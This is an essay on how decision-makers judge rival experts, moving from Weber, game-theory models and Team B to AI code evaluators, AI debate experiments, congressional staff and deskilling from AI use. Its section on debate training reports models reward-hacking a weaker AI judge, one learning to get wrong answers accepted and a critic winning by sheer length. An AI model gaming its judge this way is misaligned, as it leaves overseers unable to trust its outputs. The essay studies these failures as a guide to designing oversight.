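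Weber said that nobody could tell in general how well this worked. The method was slow, and rulers gave it up once better communications and more technical business called for quick, unambiguous decisions. They came to value unified leadership more than thorough preparation, and replaced the councils with single ministers. Weber observed that this usually happened as parliaments developed and public criticism grew. Perhaps rulers could do without the critics inside the council because they now had some outside it.

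Outside critics sometimes know more than the officials do. Weber made an exception for business because firms know their own field better than the state does and can hide things in their books more safely than an authority can in its files. A minister who regulates an industry can therefore call witnesses from it who know more than her own department, but they have money at stake.

### When rivalry informs a layman

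*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common assumption that a decision-maker will hear everything relevant if interested parties compete to persuade her. It considers evidence that she can verify, which the parties can withhold but cannot forge.

Suppose a minister is setting the size of a grant programme, and two surveys show high local need while two others show low need. Her official wants a large programme, the finance ministry wants a small one, and both have all four surveys. If the official shows her only the two high ones, she will make the programme too large, so the finance ministry gains by showing her the other two. The official likewise gains by showing her the high ones if the finance ministry hides them. She therefore sees all four, even if she does not know how many exist and believes whatever she is shown.

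A suspicious minister who knew that there were four surveys and which way her official leaned would not need the finance ministry. She could treat any missing survey as evidence of low need, so the official would do better to show her everything. A naive minister needs a second adviser who wants something different from the first. If the second adviser were an association of local councils that also wanted a large programme, both would leave out the surveys that showed low need.

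Rivalry between experts protects a naive decision-maker only if every mistake she might make would leave some informed party worse off than the right decision would, and that party can prove its case. These conditions often fail when a mistake would hurt many unorganised people. A regulator's officials and the firms they regulate might both prefer not to mention a risk to the public, which has no surveys of its own to prove the risk exists.

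Often the experts cannot prove what they say. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the right answer, and she knows what each of them wants. If both are biased in the same direction, she never does better by consulting both than by consulting the less biased one alone. An official who wants the programme 0.05 larger than the minister does will exaggerate, and a second who wants it 0.10 larger has no reason to correct him.

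If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always better than consulting only one, because each has some reason to contradict an exaggeration that would move the decision away from what he wants. A single round of advice still leaves some of the truth hidden, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other can reveal all of it. The minister must know which way each adviser leans, however, and in practice she may not discover that two apparent opponents agree on the point that matters until both have misled her.

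In both models the experts already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole asked how to get experts to look for it in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose the minister can expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. Evidence for either change takes work to find, and if she receives evidence for both or for neither, she will leave the programme alone. A contract cannot specify in advance what evidence an investigator should find, so she can base his reward only on what she decides.

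If the decision-maker pays one investigator whenever the programme changes, he will stop after finding a case for expansion, since a case for cutting would cancel it out and he would lose his payment. If she pays him whenever the programme stays the same, he can collect the money without doing anything. She can solve this problem by hiring two advocates and paying one if she expands the programme and the other if she cuts it, so that each has a reason to look for evidence on his own side. But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side then has a reason to withhold it, which does a great deal of harm unless his opponent is just as capable of finding it, in which case it does little.

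### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that before making a decision, American presidents should have advisers with different views argue in front of them. The president would act as a magistrate, listening to the advisers, questioning them and then ruling.

George thought disagreement among departments would produce a fair debate only under three conditions. The advocates must have roughly equal information, analytical staff, standing with the president, and skill in argument. The president or someone close to him must take part and supervise the process. There must also be enough time for a real exchange.

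He wanted a custodian to maintain these conditions by strengthening weak advocates, finding someone to argue for a neglected option and watching for signs that the advisers had settled matters among themselves. The custodian could not do this fairly while pressing his own policy, but Kissinger combined the two jobs under Nixon.

Roger Porter, who helped run President Ford's Economic Policy Board, described it in *Presidential Decision Making* (1980) as a working example of multiple advocacy. His book shows that a busy administration could sustain the method for more than two years. It is weaker evidence that the method improved decisions, because Porter was an insider writing about one administration.

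A minister who reads a submission at six in the evening for a decision the next morning has no time to seek competing advice. She could arrange for it in advance by requiring any department that opposes a proposal to write two pages in its own words, and by giving a junior official the job of making sure the pages reach her.

### Team B

In 1976, critics who thought the Central Intelligence Agency was underestimating the Soviet Union persuaded the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, to let three panels of outside experts examine the same secret intelligence as his analysts. The panel that became famous as Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what the Soviet leaders wanted. It concluded that they were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the agency had missed this by assuming they thought like Americans.

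Later assessments of Team B's accuracy are mostly harsh. In *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Hessing Cahn compared its forecasts with what the Soviets built. Team B had expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and there were about 235. When it found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. Pipes continued to defend the exercise. His panel mainly studied Soviet thinking, and counting bombers cannot show whether it was right about that.

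The agency's own estimates were also too high. An internal review in 1989 found that from 1974 to 1986 the agency had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The exercise therefore needed a team to argue that the agency was exaggerating, but nobody appointed one. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, the two teams probably erred in the same direction, and the second made the error larger.

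The debate failed George's test of equal resources. The agency sent fairly young analysts to face Paul Nitze, who had been arguing about Soviet strategy in Washington since the 1940s. By most accounts the outsiders won easily, but policymakers learned little about Soviet bombers from their victory.

### Assigned critics and real ones

If nobody disagrees, a decision-maker can assign someone to argue the other side as a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really held the minority view, in two sets of experiments published in 2001. Real dissent led listeners to think of more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate they tried. In one experiment, the assigned critic led people to think up more support for what they already believed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) had groups of employees and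 managers choose what to read before making a business decision. Groups whose members really disagreed chose more evenly between supporting and opposing material, and an assigned critic also helped, but less.

An assigned critic is still better than none. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who heard a devil's advocate did better than people who received only one expert's recommendation. The experiments on real dissent mainly measured what people thought about or chose to read, rather than whether they decided correctly. A minister should first look for an official who already doubts the proposal, and appoint a critic only if she cannot find one.

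An AI system told to attack a proposal is a devil's advocate in this sense, because it would have defended the proposal if asked to. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested something similar by requiring some people to consider an AI system's arguments for both possible answers to a question. It concluded that it is difficult to meaningfully help people who know that the AI is usually right.

### Two evaluators with the same blind spots

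A reviewer who doubts her AI evaluator can buy another from a different company. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict on 10% of changes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of changes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide, both are wrong with probability

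0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5%.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

As the correlation rises, the evaluators agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If each is wrong 10% of the time, agreement on 95 changes out of 100 is a sign that the second evaluator adds very little, though a reviewer may find it reassuring.

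Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Someone who buys the two best evaluators may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

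These are rates of agreement, so they cannot go into the formula above as correlations. Random choice is also a low baseline, because people who get a question wrong tend to choose the same tempting option too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does report correlations. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. If the errors of the reviewer's two evaluators were equally correlated, both would be wrong on 7.9% of changes, hardly better than one evaluator alone. However, forecasting the news is a different task from finding faults in code, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

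Adding evaluators does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote sometimes missed it because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

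Most of this research concerns models that answer questions, but Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. Each marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was often strongest for models from the marker's own company. An evaluator may likewise approve a fault in the payments change because it would have written the code the same way.

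The reviewer can measure how often two evaluators make the same mistake by testing them on a few hundred old changes whose faults her team has since found. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. For two evaluators that are each wrong 10% of the time, this share would be about 5% if their errors were independent and 38% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. She can then choose the pair with the lowest share, even if one of the two is slightly less accurate. A test program, or a colleague who reads only the code that charges customers, may share fewer of the first evaluator's weaknesses than any second model would.

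### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a person could judge a question she couldn't answer herself. Both systems can be copies of one model, because each has the job of attacking the other's case.

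Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 people and claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges said which of two statements they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

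The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it finished at only about 58%. Each part of the experiment had only about a hundred people. The result favours debate over a single advocate, but an organisation could not safely rely on judges this inaccurate to approve payments software.

Combining judges' verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' separate verdicts and weighted each by stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident were right three times in four, but they gave little more than a quarter of the verdicts. A team could apply this by having three people read the two sides separately and record their verdicts and confidence before anyone speaks.

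An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged disputed factual claims better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and that those who already held mainstream beliefs gained most. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study with 369 human judges, found that manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

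Having another AI system judge the debate may not make the verdict more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but barely changed that of most other models. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance. Panels of AI judges did badly when every member was the same model, and outnumbered members changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Mixing models from different companies reversed this pattern.

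Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge with code and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests an arrangement that needs few resources, in which the reviewer gets one independent critique of each change and she or a test program verifies it.

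Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for paying advocates hardly applies here, since a fully trained evaluator will search both sides without a reward, but it is more relevant during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. The solver's reward rose with the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic's with the share the solver lost. Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

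In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but some useful detail was lost. Kenton and colleagues think that an unrestricted debater will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. No human judged these debates, but the Team B debate suggests that people can also mistake skill in argument for knowledge of the subject.

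### When the experts disagree

Weber's tsar could not tell which of his quarrelling ministers was right. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, discusses the same problem. A layman can consider how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, how people who assess experts rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. Goldman thought the track record was probably the best guide, since a layman who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens. He also warned that further experts add nothing if they only repeat the first. This applies to fifteen models that share their mistakes.

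The reviewer can often avoid choosing between experts by turning their dispute into a question she can answer herself. If one evaluator reports that a customer who presses the button twice will pay twice, and the other calls the code safe, she can run a test to see whether the customer is charged twice. If she can't test an objection, the evaluator who raised it should at least name the code it concerns, so that a colleague can read it.

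If two evaluators each err on 10% of changes and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on 18 of the 200 changes that reach her in a week, and she has time to understand about five. They would also both be wrong on 11 others, which she would never open if she examined only the disagreements. She therefore also needs to look at a few changes on which they agree.

She needs a rule for the disagreements she cannot examine, and no evaluator can determine which rule is right for her team. If the same error rates hold for faulty and sound changes, letting either evaluator block a change on its own would let through 5.5% of the faulty ones and hold up 14.5% of the sound ones. Letting either approve a change on its own would swap those percentages. Her choice depends on how many delayed releases she would accept to prevent one double charge. A minister can face the same kind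 of choice when two officials agree on every fact about a flood barrier, but one cares more about the houses behind it and the other about the cost.

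## Keeping expertise on the decision-maker's side

Rival experts are useful to a decision-maker only while they disagree, and even then each is trying to win an argument. She can also employ her own experts to find out things that the officials she supervises have not told her. Weber observed rulers doing this with their personal cabinets.

The United States Congress was slow to do the same. Until 1946 its committees usually borrowed experts from the executive branch, according to *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015). A borrowed official may be honest, but he learned the subject inside his department, will probably return there and has good reason not to embarrass it. The committees of both houses together had little more than 300 staff in 1914 and over 3,000 a century later.

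### Whom the staff answer to and what they can see

A decision-maker's own staff can fail her by wanting something she doesn't want, or by knowing only what the department tells them.

French ministers and European commissioners have cabinets, small teams of personal aides who read what the officials send up and usually leave when their employer does. Many members of French cabinets are career officials on loan, who know where to look but expect to return to the service they are watching. British ministers have special advisers, whom they appoint with the prime minister's approval and who lose their jobs when the minister leaves office. A special adviser probably shares the minister's aims more closely than anyone else in the department. But even a senior minister has only a few special advisers, and they get most of their figures from the same officials the minister does.

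Legislatures have built larger bodies with better access. The Government Accountability Office audits the executive branch for Congress and has a legal right to agencies' records. Congress created it in 1921 and took the work away from the Treasury because the president controlled that department. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier bill that would have let Congress alone dismiss the head of the office. Congress and Wilson presumably both thought that the power to dismiss the auditor would bring influence over the audit.

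In *A Congressional Oversight Office* (2016), Kamarck, of the Brookings Institution, gives an example of information that a department is unlikely to volunteer in a submission but that the auditors' access can reveal. In March 2013 the auditors reported that claims for veterans' benefits took an average of 260 days in 2012, up from 161 in 2009, and that the department responsible could not produce a sound plan for clearing the backlog.

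The Congressional Research Service, founded in 1914, answers members' questions but has no general power to make an agency hand over documents. In 2015 its 651 employees handled 60,000 requests, or about 92 each. At that rate, most answers probably came from published material and what the staff already knew.

| Staff | Answers to | Where its information comes from | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
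| Ministerial cabinet | The minister | Papers and meetings inside the department | Some members have careers to return to there |
| Special advisers | The minister | Papers inside the department | Too few to check much |
| Congressional Research Service | Every member of Congress | Published material and what agencies agree to send | Too many requests |
| Congressional Budget Office | Congress, whose leaders choose its director | Agencies' budget data and its own forecasts | Concentrates on costs |
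| Government Accountability Office | Congress | Agencies' records, by legal right | Often reports after the decision |

The staff closest to the decision-maker tend to have the least independent information. An auditor who serves 535 members of Congress cannot share all their aims, so he offers facts that they can use for different purposes. A minister who must decide by morning whether to sign cannot wait a year for a new audit, but last year's audit of the same programme could be very useful if an adviser remembers to bring it to her.

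### Term limits

Term limits in American states were an unintended test of what happens when decision-makers lose their own expertise. In the early 1990s, 21 states limited how long legislators could serve, most often to eight years in each chamber. Members who had followed an agency for two decades had to leave, while the agency's officials stayed. In 1998, 60% of the members of Michigan's lower house were new.

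For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002. They found that term limits hardly changed what sort of people won seats but gave governors and agencies more power over legislation. Their evidence on power is legislators' own impressions, which may reflect complaints circulating in the term-limited states. The states also did not adopt limits at random, since most did so by popular vote, which not every state allows.

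Budgets provide harder evidence. The political scientist Thad Kousser wrote the book *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005). In *Legislatures Under Stress* (2025), a presentation to legislators, he compares how much legislatures changed their governors' budget requests before and after term limits took effect.

| State | Term limits | Change to governor's request, before | After |
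|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Oregon | Yes | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Maine | Yes | 26.5% | 19.2% |
| Illinois | No | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1% | 5.1% |

In the four states with limits, the average fell from 14.8% to 8.0%, while in the other two, Illinois and New Mexico, it rose from 2.8% to 5.6%. This is better evidence of cause than the survey, because anything that affected all American legislatures in those years should have affected those two as well. But there are only six states, and those with limits started higher, so they had further to fall. The spreadsheet behind the figures contains an older calculation for Maine that shows almost no change, from 29.1% to 28.2%. Colorado's figures are identical to its higher education figures, so they may cover only higher education. In California, the changes to health spending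 fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, but those to higher education hardly moved.

In a detailed study for the Public Policy Institute of California, Bruce Cain and Kousser also found that after term limits took effect, the state's legislature screened out fewer bills and changed the governor's budget less.

The consequences for policy are less clear. Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, reviewed the research and concluded that less experienced legislators supervised agencies less, but that the resulting policies were not noticeably better or worse. Niemi also helped run the 2002 survey, so the review is not an independent check on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the legislators may have lost real authority to governors and officials whose goals were fairly close to their own. If so, the loss would do little visible harm until the two sides wanted different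 things.

### Congress and the president's orders

Bolton and Thrower counted executive orders to study whether a better-staffed Congress restrains presidents. These orders are instructions from the president to federal agencies, and they need no vote in Congress. A president whose opponents control Congress has more reason to govern by order. But a Congress with enough staff to write detailed laws and follow up on them can leave an opposing president less room to do so.

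Bolton and Thrower examined executive orders for every year from 1905 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones. Before 1945, presidents issued 55% more orders in years of divided government, when the other party controlled at least one house of Congress. From 1945 on, they issued 10% fewer in such years. Congress greatly enlarged its staff between the two periods. Then, instead of comparing periods, Bolton and Thrower estimated how the effect varied with the number of committee staff. By their coefficients, divided government is associated with about 36% more orders when the committees have 300 staff and about 21% fewer when they have 3,000. The effect disappears at roughly 1,100 staff.

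These figures look more precise than they are. Only six years before 1945 had divided government, although two other measures of disagreement gave similar results. Nobody recorded the number of staff for most years before 1970, so Bolton and Thrower estimated it by drawing straight lines between the years they had. The fall after 1945 also narrowly misses statistical significance if the second period starts a year or two later. Much else about American government changed in the 1940s. Bolton and Thrower found that changes in the size of the president's staff did not explain the pattern, but they could not rule out everything else that grew along with Congress.

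*Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020, reports that under divided government presidents are more likely to use memoranda and other less visible instruments in place of executive orders. Some of their apparent restraint may therefore be the same kind of action under another name. Similarly, a reviewer who counts the changes sent to her for approval could mistake relabelling for restraint if programmers respond to stricter checking by calling more of their work "configuration".

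Staff are of little use to a legislature that cannot act on what they find. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, argue that executives are freer to act alone when the parties are far apart and majorities are narrow, because the legislature then struggles to retaliate. Similarly, a minister whose excellent adviser tells her at nine that all three options are bad will still have to sign one of them by ten if she has no fallback.

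### Short-lived ministers and a closed office

Ministers face something like a term limit, though no law sets one. Between 2010 and 2024, British prime ministers appointed sixteen housing ministers, about one every ten or eleven months. A minister who spends her first six months learning what the department does may have only a few months left to use that knowledge, and her officials know that they can often wait for her successor.

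The damage this does is hard to measure. The political scientist John Huber found in 1998 that parliamentary governments that reshuffled ministers more were less successful at containing health care costs. But governments in trouble reshuffle their ministers and also miss their targets, so the reshuffles may be partly a symptom of the trouble. High turnover among officials also narrows the gap in expertise between them and their ministers. The British officials whom Page and Jenkins interviewed had not been in their posts long, so a minister who stayed for three years could know more about a policy than the people briefing her.

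In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied scientific questions for it since the 1970s under a board with equal numbers from both parties. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted wider use of lie detectors on federal employees. The office reviewed the research for a House committee and found that the scientific evidence for the tests was limited. Few members of Congress could have reached that conclusion themselves, and the administration had no reason to tell them the evidence was limited.

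The new Republican majority stopped the office's funding to save about $22 million a year. Nobody can show how Congress would have voted with the office still open, so the later blunders that its defenders often blame on the closure are weak evidence of its effects. The majority also cut about 800 House committee staff, according to Kamarck, so even a sudden decline in the quality of technology law would have had several possible causes. The closure is better evidence of how vulnerable such staff are. Their work helps whoever governs next as much as the people who pay for them, and a party that distrusts a finding can abolish the office that produced it. Kamarck complains that Congress has been "dumbing itself down", and notes that the Congressional Research Service lost 13% of its purchasing power between 2010 and 2016 while its workload grew.

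### Depending on the new experts

One objection to hiring one's own experts is that a minister who cannot judge her officials cannot judge her advisers either. Nixon, for example, came to depend on Kissinger to choose which options he saw. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators under term limits tend to hire more experienced staff. They also report that California's bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because members relied more on the staff who drafted them. In *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell concluded that power was moving towards governors "and possibly legislative staffers".

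Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough answer. Suppose the minister investigates nothing herself. Her officials find out what the options are worth nine times in ten, with a congruence of 0.6. If her favourite option is worth B to her, approving whatever they propose is worth 0.9 × 0.6B, or 0.54B. She then hires staff who find out half the time, independently of the officials, and follows their advice whenever they have any. If the staff have a congruence of c, she can expect

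0.5cB + 0.5 × 0.54B

With perfectly loyal staff, this comes to 0.77B. With staff no more loyal than the officials, it is still 0.57B, because the staff will sometimes know the answer when the officials do not. She loses by listening to the staff only if c is below 0.54. The objection is correct that she is still not deciding for herself, but she can be considerably better off.

She can also make her staff easier to judge than her officials. The Congressional Budget Office publishes its estimates, so economists outside the government can find mistakes in them, whereas only the minister reads a special adviser's private note. She could ask her adviser to show where a submission might be wrong instead of recommending an option. That would give her questions to put to the officials, and their answers might teach her something. The adviser could still mislead her by staying silent, particularly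 if he hopes to work in the industry the decision affects.

### A chatbot's second opinion

An AI system can act as staff for a decision-maker who has none. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite, according to Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT*.

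Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to the Swedish prime minister's use of AI in his role. She said that AI cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and simply reflects the views of those who built it, and that the more he relied on it for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. According to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, the official reply was that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that they served more "as a ballpark".

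That precaution limits what the chatbot can do for Kristersson. It has much of what Weber called technical knowledge, and no Swedish official wrote its answer, so he might learn from it about a Danish scheme that his ministry had left out. But without the ministry's confidential files, it cannot detect that the ministry miscounted the applicants.

Dignum's remark about voting also applies to special advisers, whom nobody elects either. But a parliamentary committee can question an adviser and his minister can dismiss him, and neither has the same power over the chatbot's supplier. Dignum's warning about overconfidence is a prediction, and nobody in the dispute pointed to a decision that the chatbot had changed for better or worse.

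The United Arab Emirates has gone much further. In June 2025 it announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. In September 2026 the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, they assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects and make recommendations "drawn from an approved set of inputs and sources".

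Whoever approves that set controls much of what the cabinet will hear. If it contains only what the ministries submit, ministers will receive up to 32 analyses of the same material. If it also includes audit reports, complaints from the public and figures from abroad, the system's analyses could contradict a ministry's submission. The government said the system would improve the speed and quality of decisions, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it has improved either.

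A reviewer who uses an evaluator from the company whose AI wrote the code is like a congressional committee before 1946 using an expert on loan from the department it oversaw. She would do better to choose her own evaluator, write its instructions herself, and give it records that the coding system did not produce. For the payments change, these might include past refunds, customers' complaints and a list of faults in earlier versions.

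### Skill after AI assistance

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal chooses to learn less when her adviser is good. People may also lose skills they already have, without choosing to, if an AI system does part of their work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible polyps (growths that may become cancerous) on the screen.

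A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI system for detecting polyps. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a common kind of precancerous polyp, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified this as the only direct evidence of lost skill its search found. The review also notes that the study was not randomised, and that the season or the mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

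Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
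|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not measured | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was running, but neither group was significantly better or worse after it was removed. Much of the apparent gain that remained among the inexperienced doctors reflects who did the examinations. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates to begin with, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost exactly the same as before the AI was introduced.

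The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study, because its results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish centres were also using AI routinely at the time of the later examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working entirely without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller Polish study, found that training with AI improved trainees' later examinations, but it compared only six doctors. Together, these studies make it plausible that experienced people who use AI every day lose some skill, but they do not establish how common or how lasting the loss is.

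People who are still learning a skill may have more to lose. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers use a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the assistant very probably caused the difference, though the results may not predict what people know after a year.

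All these people were still doing the work, with AI helping them. A reviewer who reads a one-page evaluation and opens two files hardly practises reading code, so her skill may fade faster. She could check by reading a few changes each month before opening the evaluation and writing down the faults she finds. Over a year or two, she can compare her notes with the faults that come to light later and see whether she is missing more than she used to.

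### Why an organisation might prefer a worse AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study the related problem of people who could still do the work but no longer try. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the principal an AI system that investigates for her. With probability E the AI finds the best project for her, and otherwise it reports nothing. A human employee can also investigate, and with probability e he learns what the projects are worth. He prefers a project of his own, which is worth αB to her.

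If the AI has the final say, the principal can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, the same formula as before. But she no longer chooses E by deciding how hard to study, and the employee knows how reliable the AI is. His work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he puts in less effort as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling asleep at the wheel.

In their worked example the employee chooses e = 1 − E. If his congruence is 0.9, the principal's results are as follows.

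| AI finds the answer (E) | Employee finds the answer (e) | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90B |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78B |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72B |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78B |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90B |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00B |

The decision-maker is better off with no AI than with one that finds the answer eight times in ten, which would bring her 0.84B. If she already has an AI with E below 0.44, she would prefer a slightly worse one, because the employee's extra effort would be worth more to her than the answers the AI would no longer find. If the employee has the final say instead, she should use the AI only if E is at least as high as his congruence.

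Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this. An excellent system replaces the employee. If the system is weak and the employee is loyal, with effort that hardly depends on the AI, the employee keeps the decision and the organisation benefits from any improvement to the system. In the third case, the organisation may let the AI decide but deliberately keep it unreliable, so that the employee stays alert. In the fourth, it may let the employee decide but bias the AI towards projects he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid having to fall back on its recommendation.

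These conclusions depend heavily on how well the employee does without AI. In the example, he always finds the answer on his own. If effort were twice as burdensome for him, he would find it only half the time, and a more reliable AI would then benefit the principal at every level of E. A reviewer with twelve thousand lines to read by tomorrow would miss many faults on her own, so her team should probably want the best evaluator it can get.

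The basic model also assumes that the AI either finds the right answer or reports that it has found nothing. An actual evaluator can recommend approving a faulty change as confidently as a sound one, and this is the danger that most worries the decision-maker. Her inattention therefore does more harm than the model implies, because she is needed even when the AI gives an answer. Athey and colleagues offer a purely theoretical argument, which they did not test on any real organisation.

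An organisation also has less wasteful ways to keep people trying than deliberately installing a poor evaluator. A team that did that would have to explain its choice to customers who were charged twice because the evaluator missed an error. It could instead install a good evaluator and withhold its verdict until the reviewer had recorded her own, so that she could not rely on it while reading. This takes as long as reviewing without AI, so a reviewer who receives two hundred changes a week could do it only for the five or so she has time to understand.

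## Inspecting the experts' work

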